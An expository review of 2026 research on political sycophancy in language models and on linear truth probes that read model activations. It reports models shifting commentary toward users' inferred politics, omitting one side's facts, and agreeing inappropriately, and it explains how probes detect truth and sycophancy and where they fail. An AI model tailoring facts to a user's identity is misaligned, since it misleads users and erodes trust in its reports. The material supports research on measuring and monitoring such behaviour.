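A user's politics can influence a reply even when the user expresses no opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 short news items about US policy, each with evidence for a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. They asked for a commentary of up to 200 words. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine political groups defined by the Pew Research Center, some had the user argue for one side without giving an identity, and the rest contained both cues or neither. Three judge models scored each commentary from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

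All 13 models shifted towards the politics that the identity implied. Fu and colleagues measured a model's susceptibility as the difference between its shift for right-leaning users and its shift for left-leaning ones. For identity, that difference was 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama-3.3-70B. For stated opinion, it was 10.3 for Llama and −5.2 for Kimi, which moved away from the user's position. A tester who used only stated opinions would therefore have rated Kimi as robust. Across all 13 models, those more susceptible to identity tended to be less susceptible to stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76), though 13 models are too few to trust the exact ordering.

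When a user gave both cues, the models' average shifts ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points, well below the 6.6 to 10.5 expected from adding the separate effects. When the cues conflicted, identity sometimes had the larger effect. For a user described as a "Committed Conservative" who argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi's commentary shifted 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B's shifted 6.8.

One possible flaw in the design is that identity appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, while the opinion appeared in the user's message. A model might weight the two places differently. Fu and colleagues swapped the positions for two models, one more sensitive to identity and one more sensitive to opinion, and both effects remained significant.

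Tailoring by identity was also harder to spot, because a user who has expressed no view has little reason to suspect that the reply is selective. The judges found that replies left out one side's facts 9% of the time at baseline, 20% when the prompt gave only an identity, and 28% when it gave only an opinion.

These were policy questions, and the prompt both gave the user's background and asked for an opinion, which encourages the model to tailor its answer. For vaccine safety, the numbers are at most evidence by analogy, but they are a good reason to test identity and opinion separately.

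### The words the user chooses

People who disagree about an issue also tend to describe it differently, so a sceptic may word a question differently from a supporter even when neither says anything about themselves. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, separated the wording of a question from information about the user. They tested ten models on ten political topics, including climate policy, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

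One treatment swapped only contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The average stance differed by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the wording suggested. The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

Another treatment changed the premise, so one version of an immigration question might mention pressure on public services and the other economic growth. This produced a larger difference, 1.14 points, but it is harder to interpret. Immigration can strain services and help the economy at once, so answers that agree with both premises don't necessarily contradict each other.

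In the third treatment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept the question the same and put a user biography before it, using 2,700 biographies that combined political ideology, race, gender, age and education. The gap between answers for liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The other traits had little effect. In the models with downloadable weights, stated ideology accounted for 12 to 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and none of the other traits accounted for more than 2%.

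Refusals can hide part of an audience effect if a tester averages only the answers that came back. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts, and it failed more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore left it out of the biography analysis.

Because wording also affects the answers, comparing transcripts from real sceptics and real supporters mixes several causes. It's worth testing both fixed wording, which isolates the effect of the user's identity or opinion, and each group's natural wording, which gives a better idea of the answers its members receive.

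### Memory and long conversations

Chat assistants increasingly keep a record of their users, so a cue about who is asking may be weeks old. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who averaged 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

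The researchers compared replies given with no history, with the student's own conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from those conversations. They also pasted in unrelated synthetic chats of the same length. Three of the models show why that last control matters:

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with unrelated chats | Change with the student's own chats | Change with a memory profile |
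|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points | +45 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points | No significant change |

For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, the students' own chats had little more effect than any long text would have had. The memory profiles had a much larger effect, but they came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of that effect. Testing this would require giving the same instruction with an irrelevant profile. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the students' chats or their profiles. The figures for Llama may be less reliable because the researchers had to discard many of its contexts after it produced gibberish.

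Political mirroring, by contrast, depended on whether the model could infer the student's politics. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain one possible policy on each of ten topics, including climate change, and had the students rate how closely the explanations matched their own views on a four-point scale. Access to a student's history made no significant difference on average, but ratings rose with the accuracy of the model's inference about the student's politics. Each one-point increase in accuracy, on a five-point scale, was associated with a rise of 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A test of remembered history should therefore check what the model can infer about the user, since even a long history may have no effect if it has no political content.

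Bhattacharjee and colleagues invented their users, which allowed tighter controls. They wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to draw inappropriate agreement for a particular persona, and sent them to 14 models. Placing that persona's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while placing somebody else's profile there changed the rate little. The matching profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus at the low end and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini at the high end.

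The effect was weaker when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, with the rate only 2.42 points above the baseline. That conversation on its own lowered the rate by 1.45 points, whereas the unrelated chats in the students' experiment raised it for some models. The difference may come from the topics, which were mathematics, science and coding in the technical conversation and general information and writing tasks in the students' experiment. Unrelated conversations are evidently not interchangeable as controls, so testers would do well to try more than one kind.

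### Telling tone from content

A model can speak more gently to a sceptic without giving up the science. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, distinguish receptiveness, which means showing a willingness to engage with the other person's view, from deference, which means changing one's judgement to suit that person. Their own illustration concerns a bad poem. The same grid works for a user who says that the MMR vaccine causes autism:

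| | Keeps the finding | Gives up the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | "I can see why the timing worries you. The vaccine doesn't cause autism." | "I can see why the timing worries you. The vaccine may well be the cause." |
| Dismissive | "You're wrong. The vaccine doesn't cause autism." | "Yes, it does." |

Common measures of sycophancy can mistake a warmer tone for a change in substance. Isley and colleagues had a language model rewrite human replies to people who had described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The rewrites were meant to sound more receptive, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. They still scored much higher on a combined measure of sycophancy, which counts features such as validation and positivity. A tester can check any scoring method the same way by rewriting a neutral reply about vaccines more warmly without changing its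 finding. If the score changes, the method is responding to tone.

To isolate content, the researchers presented each conflict twice, once as the user's own story and once in the third person, and compared only the verdicts. A pair scores 1 if the model is more lenient towards the user in the first-person version, 0 if it is harsher, and 0.5 if the verdict is the same. An average of 0.5 means no overall deference. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. A model that is too lenient in some cases and too harsh in just as many others could also average 0.5, so the share of unchanged verdicts is worth reporting too.

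For charged claims, the equivalent of the verdict is the readers' rating of how probable the reply makes the claim sound. If that rating is the same for the sceptic and the supporter, only the tone has changed. The research behind the receptiveness measure treats hedging as a sign of openness, and it may be no more than that in an argument about manners, but hedging on a settled finding counts as a change of content. So does omitting facts. Replies might reject the link between the vaccine and autism for every user but tell only some of them that the original study was retracted for fraud. Listing the main facts in the neutral reply and checking which ones each audience receives would catch such omissions.

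Warmth seems worth keeping. In an experiment with 200 people, participants preferred the more receptive replies and expected the person asking to be more likely to listen to them, although nobody measured whether that person would. But simply telling a model to be receptive also raised its deference score, from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini. When the models wrote their answers first and then used a tool to revise the tone, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies still became much more receptive.

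### What preference data rewards

A general tendency to agree with users would be enough to make a model tailor its answers, even if no developer had trained it to consider users' politics. To agree with both a parent who distrusts vaccines and one who trusts them, a model has to give them different answers. The usual explanation is that models learn this tendency from human raters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how far raters favour agreement in three collections of human comparisons. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was only 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

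Much of the preference was also for agreeing with users who were right. On valid factual claims, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morality and relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly disfavoured it. The preference evidently depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge, though results for moral claims are a poor guide to how raters would judge claims about vaccines.

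A subtler version of the explanation could still be true. If users are usually right, raters will often reward agreement for good reasons, and a model could still learn that agreement itself is rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a model on the human data to test it.

The researchers ran a training experiment with automated judges, which many developers use alongside human raters or in place of them. A language model wrote grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without any mention of sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training on such rules, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite of each value. The researchers had chosen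 these 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random moved the model in both directions. The experiment therefore identifies one way that well-meant grading rules can produce tailoring, but it doesn't measure how much of the tailoring in commercial assistants arises this way.

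## How a truth probe reads a model's activations

A truth probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, can help show whether those activations change when the model's answer does. A tester trains the probe on undisputed claims before applying it to politically charged ones.

### The procedure

1. Collect several hundred short statements on uncontested subjects, half of them true. Marks and Tegmark used sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false).
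2. Run the model on each statement and save its activations at one layer and one token, often the closing full stop. In Llama-3.1-8B, that gives 4,096 numbers per statement.
3. Fit the probe to the saved activations and the true or false labels.
4. Test it on whole subjects that were absent from the training set.
5. Score the charged claims, their negations and their uncharged partners without refitting anything.

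The training set excludes charged claims because a probe fitted to labelled claims about climate and vaccines might learn which claims one political camp accepts. The probe therefore has to generalize from claims about cities and numbers to claims about vaccines, which probes often fail to do.

### Three ways to fit a probe

Logistic regression gives each activation a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the statement is true:

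p = σ(w · (h − m))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, m is the average list over the training statements and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and σ again maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Fitting finds the weights that minimise the average of this penalty, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

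−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A true statement with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the fit. The method relies on a flat boundary separating truths from falsehoods, and on the same boundary holding for new subjects. Marks and Tegmark point out that if the training statements also vary in some other feature whose direction overlaps with that of truth, the regression tilts its weights to avoid the interference. It may still sort the statements well, but the weights no longer point along the direction of truth.

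The difference of class means is simpler. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

This assumes that everything except truth averages out between the two groups. If most of the false statements contain "not", the direction will partly encode "not".

Contrast-consistent search needs no truth labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave the model each question with both answers attached, so "Are cats mammals?" appeared once with "Yes" and once with "No". They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", to remove the effect of the final word. Then they fitted a probe of the form p = σ(θ · h + b), where b is a constant, to minimise the average of:

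[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The left-hand term penalises pairs whose probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to everything, so the right-hand term penalises probabilities close to 0.5. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, and a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The final estimate averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.85 for the first pair.

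The probe fits equally well with "true" and "false" swapped, so someone still has to decide which end of its scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better on the test set, but a few known facts would be enough. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method also assumes truth is the most prominent difference left between the two versions of a claim. This is risky for charged claims, because the "Yes" and "No" versions also differ in who would agree with them. Training without labels keeps the tester's opinions about vaccines out of the probe, but training on labelled sentences about cities does too.

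Changing the negation in a statement is a useful check on such a probe. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied contrast-consistent search to harmful and harmless statements in 16 models, and replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". Consistency scores got worse in the models that had represented the statements coherently, which is what should happen if the probe responds to the meaning of "not". The same substitution would work for "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism".

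### A worked example

Suppose a model had only two activations per statement. Known falsehoods average (1, 2) and known truths average (4, 6), so the direction between them is θ = (3, 4). The MMR claim lands at (3, 4), which is (2, 2) away from the average falsehood. Its internal truth score is:

θ · (h − μ(false)) / (θ · θ) = (3 × 2 + 4 × 2) / (3² + 4²) = 14/25 = 0.56

The same formula gives the average falsehood a score of 0 and the average truth a score of 1. A claim at (5.5, 8) scores 1.5, so the score isn't a probability.

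Whether 0.56 is high depends on how much the values for the known statements vary. If they typically differ from their group's average by 0.1, the claim resembles neither group, but if they typically differ by 0.5, it could belong to either.

The score also depends on the choice of probe. A second claim at (7, 1) lies far from the MMR claim but also scores 0.56, because the projection ignores differences at right angles to θ. Suppose that, among statements with the same truth value, the first activation has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and the two vary independently. Marks and Tegmark describe a correction, equivalent to the standard method of linear discriminant analysis, which here divides each entry of θ by the variance of the matching activation. The direction becomes (1/3, 4), the MMR claim scores 0.51 and the second claim falls to −0.12. A score therefore means little unless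 testers also report how they fitted the probe.

For logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, the same rescaling applies to the raw sum, before σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If r is the raw sum for a claim, the claim's score is (r − r₀)/(r₁ − r₀), where r₀ and r₁ are the average raw sums for known falsehoods and known truths. Those averages should come from statements outside the training set, because a probe usually separates its training data better than it separates new statements. If a claim and its negation both score 0.9, the probe is responding to something they share.

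### The founding results

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on ten datasets. Across five models, its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Several datasets involved classifying reviews by sentiment or articles by topic, so "true" often meant only that a label fitted a text.

They also put a string of wrongly answered questions before the real one. In a model called UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model represented the truth while giving a different answer, though two other results complicate that reading. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' behaviour, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. The probe also stayed accurate only in the half of UnifiedQA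 that reads the prompt, while its accuracy in the half that writes the answer fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network, which can draw a curved boundary, on statements labeled true or false. They wrote or collected 6,084 statements on six topics, trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B, each at the best of five layers. On scientific facts, the figures were 68% and 83%. The probe could score a false statement clearly low without scoring a related true one clearly high. In OPT, "The Earth is flat" scored 0.03, while "The world is round and rotates" scored only 0.62.

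Marks and Tegmark used much plainer statements and tested whether a probe trained on one subject would work on another. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain such results. After training on statements about cities and their negations, a classifier given only the words scored 50% on negated Spanish translations, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 96% and 99%.

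In the same check, a difference-of-means probe trained only on "x is larger than y" statements correctly classified "x is smaller than y" statements just 7% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55% of the time in the 70B version. The 7% score is more informative than one near 50% because it means the probe had learned something that reverses with the wording. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer.

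### Transfer to new subjects

A probe that does well on one set of questions can fail on another. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Logistic regression scored 82% on held-out questions from the same set but 54% on eight other datasets, and the difference of means fell from 77% to 51%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%, and accuracy stayed high with as few as ten examples per dataset. Variety evidently matters more than volume, so a tester should add statements about chemistry, history and medicine before adding more about cities.

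Probes work better on larger models, except at detecting sycophancy, which matters a great deal for this topic. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B using statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But they scored only about 0.55 at telling sycophantic answers from honest ones on science and mathematics questions where a user claimed expertise and named a preferred answer.

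A probe trained on all the types of data together, including sycophantic answers, worked on all of them. So a direction that works across them exists, but training on plain facts alone doesn't find it. A probe trained only on plain facts may still accurately score "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism" as a bare sentence. It is much less reliable for detecting a sycophantic denial in the model's reply to a sceptic.

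Ying and colleagues could predict almost all of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98) from how closely two probes' directions aligned, when they gave more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. This suggests an easy check, which is to fit a second probe to uncharged science claims and see whether its direction aligns with the general probe's.

Probes also transfer less well to harder statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes trained on simple city statements did much worse on statements that required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports, from fourteen small models, that the larger the share of facts a model can't produce, the further a single direction falls behind a full linear probe. Charged claims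 used as test items should therefore be short and rely on recall, like "Nuclear power causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal", rather than require arithmetic on several figures.

Researchers disagree about whether a flat boundary is enough. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) studied models of two to three billion parameters, using the models' own answers to trivia questions. Wrong answers may differ from right ones in length or style, and a probe can use those differences to tell them apart. The researchers therefore added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was correct. They balanced the set so that neither the answer nor the added word could predict the label alone.

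Small neural networks trained this way on one trivia collection scored between 0.57 and 0.74 (AUROC) on two others. They beat linear probes in five of six comparisons, and networks trained with ordinary labels in five of six. However, the probes trained with ordinary labels read a different token, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. An AUROC of 0.7 is useful for ranking a thousand answers but provides very little evidence about a single claim on vaccines.

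### Layer, token and turn

Truth probes are unreliable in a model's early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onward. But up to layer 10, it labeled almost all true negated sentences false and almost all false ones true. It classified both kinds of sentence accurately only from the middle layers onward. The best layer also varies by model and by text. For OPT, Azaria and Mitchell got their best results at layer 20 on statements they supplied and at layer 28 on sentences the model had written.

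A tester who picks from 32 layers after seeing the probe's results on the charged claims can probably find a layer that shows a gap. The tester should instead pick the layer using only uncharged validation statements, as Bhandari and colleagues did.

Context is another reason to prefer the middle layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the direction separating true from false completions with and without a supporting passage. Its data included 618 fact-checks on science and 907 on politics, which brings it closer to charged claims than most probe research. The two directions were almost at right angles in early layers and closest around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. On the political fact-checks, the angle between them widened again in later layers in three of the four models. The directions never fully coincided, so a probe trained on bare sentences loses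 some precision inside a conversation even at the best layer.

Probes often read the closing full stop because attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the last position can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark found the final word less reliable, since statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true. A probe trained at one position should be tested again before it is used at another. Bhandari and colleagues applied probes trained on the added "True" or "False" to the end of the bare answer. The probes still worked in Gemma, but they were near chance in Llama and not significantly better than chance in Qwen.

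A tester can also add "Is the following correct?" before the statement. Poulis and colleagues found that this helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to facts, but for simple factual statements, the directions found with the question were almost at right angles to those found without it. The question also changes what the tester is measuring, because the model may not evaluate a claim until someone asks it to. For example, it may not evaluate whether vaccines cause autism when a parent asks about vaccine appointments. Burns and colleagues say their method requires a model that can evaluate the claim and actively does so.

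A claim in the user's turn is presented as the user's assertion, so its activations may mix the truth of the claim with information about who believes it. A claim in the model's turn is presented as something the model has said. Probing the model's own free-form replies is more realistic but less accurate. Azaria and Mitchell's OPT probe scored at most 64% on sentences the model had written, and 71% after they raised the cut-off for "true" to about 0.88. The cleanest way to compare audiences is probably to put the same sentence in the model's turn every time and change only the audience cue before it. If the claim comes before the cue, the score will be the same for every audience, because attention can't carry the cue back to the claim.

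### Retraining after fine-tuning

A probe may or may not still work after the model is updated. Du and colleagues found that a truth direction from a base model could still steer the post-trained version. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that detect harmful prompts. By contrast, the probes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, restored them in all nine cases.

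Retraining a probe takes little compute, and *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) recommends it whenever the labelled statements are still available. But a retrained probe can adapt to a change in the model and so hide it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead fits probes to the unmodified model, using 1,600 statements from four datasets, then applies them unchanged to fine-tuned versions of models including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

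It makes sense to run both the old probe and a new one. If the old probe fails on plain facts and the new one succeeds, the representation has moved but the information is still there. If both fail, fine-tuning may have damaged the information, or it may now take a form that this kind of probe can't read. Scores from two versions of a model are comparable only after rescaling each version's scores against its scores on known truths and falsehoods.

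### Steering

Steering tests whether the model uses what a probe reads. A tester adds the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes.

Marks and Tegmark asked Llama-2 models to label Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE. They scaled each direction so that adding it once would turn the average falsehood into the average truth, which is a step from 0 to 1 on the internal truth score. If d is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect on false statements is:

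[d(false, steered) − d(false)] / [d(true) − d(false)]

Suppose d averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the average for false statements to 0.1. Steering has then raised d by 0.7 out of a gap of 1.4, so the effect is 0.5. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

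| Training statements | Probe | Effect in Llama-2-13B | Effect in Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Cities and their negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The three city probes classified the translations about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction drives the output. The direction in the bottom row came from text with no truth value and made an unreliable truth probe, yet it steered the output strongly, perhaps because true translations also tend to be probable text. A positive steering result therefore shows that the output depends on the direction, but not that the direction represents truth.

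Null results are harder to interpret. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. The general direction, which detected every kind of truth well, lowered them by about 7%. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. If so, the general direction would still be useful for monitoring.

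A null result can also mean that the push was too small or at the wrong layer, or that later layers compensated for it, so it doesn't show that the information is missing. Before drawing conclusions from a hedged vaccine reply, a tester has to show that the same push at the same layer flips the model's verdict on plain statements, and that an equally large push in a random direction doesn't. If the original push then leaves the hedge unchanged, the hedge probably doesn't depend on the direction being tested.

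## What a truth probe may be reading instead of truth

A truth probe learns to predict the labels on its training statements, and for simple facts, many other properties predict those labels as well as truth does. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also a common sentence, a popular belief and the answer people expect from an assistant. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists eleven such properties, including "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that learned any of them instead of truth would still do well on ordinary test statements.

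On charged claims, these properties come apart:

| Property | "Paris is in France" | "The MMR vaccine causes autism" |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No |
| Commonly written | Yes | Yes, partly in articles that rebut it |
| Widely believed | Yes | By a minority, and more in one party than the other |
| Endorsed by official sources | Yes | No, though the CDC now treats the wider question of vaccines as open |
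| Believed by the user | Almost certainly | Depends on the user |
| Expected from the assistant | Yes | Depends on the prompt and on how developers trained the model |

The clearest early failure involved negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA-30B, and the probes classified scientific facts with 81 to 83% accuracy. On negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy was 37 to 41%, worse than guessing, because the probes mostly classified a sentence and its negation the same way. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

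Contrast-consistent search, the method that needs no truth labels, did no better. Its loss fell almost to zero, but its accuracy stayed between 50 and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the tester can always swap the two labels. At the last layer, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving sentences without a negation an average of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04.

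Researchers have since found better ways to handle negation, such as reading truth from two directions in the activations instead of one. They could do this because they knew which property to vary. Ruling out in the same way that a probe is reading "believed by most people" requires truths that most people reject and falsehoods that most people accept, and ordinary training sets contain few of either.

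### Common sentences and popular beliefs

True statements are usually more probable as text than false ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) reversed this by showing a model several questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made a false answer to the next question more probable than the true one. They built similar tests for two other properties, and each of the eight published probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests.

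The problem is worse for charged claims because the probability of a sentence depends on who is talking. After a user has attacked vaccines in three messages, another false claim against them is a more likely continuation. A probe that tracks likelihood would then give that claim a higher score, and a tester could mistake this for a change in what the model represents as true.

Popular belief is harder to isolate, but one experiment provides a hint. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, collected false claims that people once accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They trained Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures and measured the claims' internal truth scores. The claims scored 0.43 after training, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above an ordinary falsehood. Past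 popularity could explain that, but the claims may also be harder to judge than the statements used to set the scale, since even truths from the same eras scored only 0.86.

A probe could also pick up the beliefs of one political group. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that a model trained to predict internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups believe. A probe that tracked what educated liberals believe would be right about climate change, evolution and vaccines. To distinguish it from a probe that tracks truth, the tests need to include claims that the left resists, as does the list of questions.

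### Reported expert opinion

Truth and expert acceptance are almost impossible to separate on politically charged claims, because testers use scientific agreement to decide which claims are true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain that test sets need settled, unambiguous facts, and that on such facts "true" coincides with "accepted by the scientific community". They would exclude a claim like "climate change will cause a global economic recession by 2050", even though people want to know what a model represents about it.

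For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a probe reads truth or expert endorsement. If a model's activations encode that scientists reject a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and its reply calls the link "still debated", the reply misrepresents information the model has encoded. The difference matters more when reports about experts change but the evidence doesn't, as happened when the CDC rewrote its page. The output of a probe that reads official endorsement would change after the model saw the new page, even if the model still represented the evidence correctly.

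### Somebody else's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss used in contrast-consistent search does not favor truth over any other yes-or-no property of a question, such as "a Republican would say yes" or "the question mentions fruit". If a probe gives the "Yes" version of each question the property's value h (1 or 0) and the "No" version 1 − h, the two scores add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both penalties in the loss are zero. The theorem shows that such a probe would be optimal, but not that training would find it or that a linear probe could express it.

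Experiments showed that training a probe often finds something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model called Chinchilla to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice. Probes trained without labels then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. The prompt had described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, which made her opinion unusually prominent. In a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

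In a subtler version, the task was to sort texts by topic. Alice, who was described in the prompt as disliking capitalism, answered the examples correctly except when a text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Other label-free methods mostly gave the right answer.

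Farquhar and colleagues caution that, in the film-review test, the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's line matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than an opinion. Logistic regression trained with labels worked well throughout, so these results are mainly evidence against label-free probes.

Labels don't fully remove the problem, because labelled training sets seldom include cases where a character's belief differs from the truth. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues therefore tell the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. A probe that gives the wrong product a higher score is reading Nora's belief. In conversations about climate or vaccines, the user often signals an opinion, and a probe could read that opinion instead of the truth.

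### The answer the assistant is supposed to give

Developers train assistants to answer factual questions correctly, so the true answer is normally also the expected one. To separate truth from expectation, von Klinski and colleagues asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that tracks obedience to instructions scores the wrong answer higher. Politically charged claims could mislead such a probe even without a formatting instruction, because a model trained to be even-handed on divisive subjects may treat a hedge as the expected answer.

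Lampinen and colleagues used a simpler method to show how far the expected answer can pull a probe from the truth. They took balanced yes-or-no questions, attached both possible answers to each, and read the activations of Gemma 3 27B at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression trained on basic science questions then gave every answer a raw score φ. Lampinen and colleagues summarised the scores for a set of questions as a margin:

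margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here q is a question, a⁺ is its factual answer, a⁻ is its non-factual answer, and Σ means the sum over all questions. Suppose the factual and non-factual answers score 3 and −2 on one question, and 2 and −1 on another. The margin is 5 + 3 = 8. If the scores later change to −1 and 2 on the first question, and 1 and 0 on the second, the margin is −3 + 1 = −2. The margin is negative even though the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly, so testers should report the number of questions where the non-factual answer scores higher, as well as the total.

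The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse all its answers. The margin shrank, then turned negative after two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general questions dropped from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe had apparently learned which answer was appropriate, which is normally the factual one.

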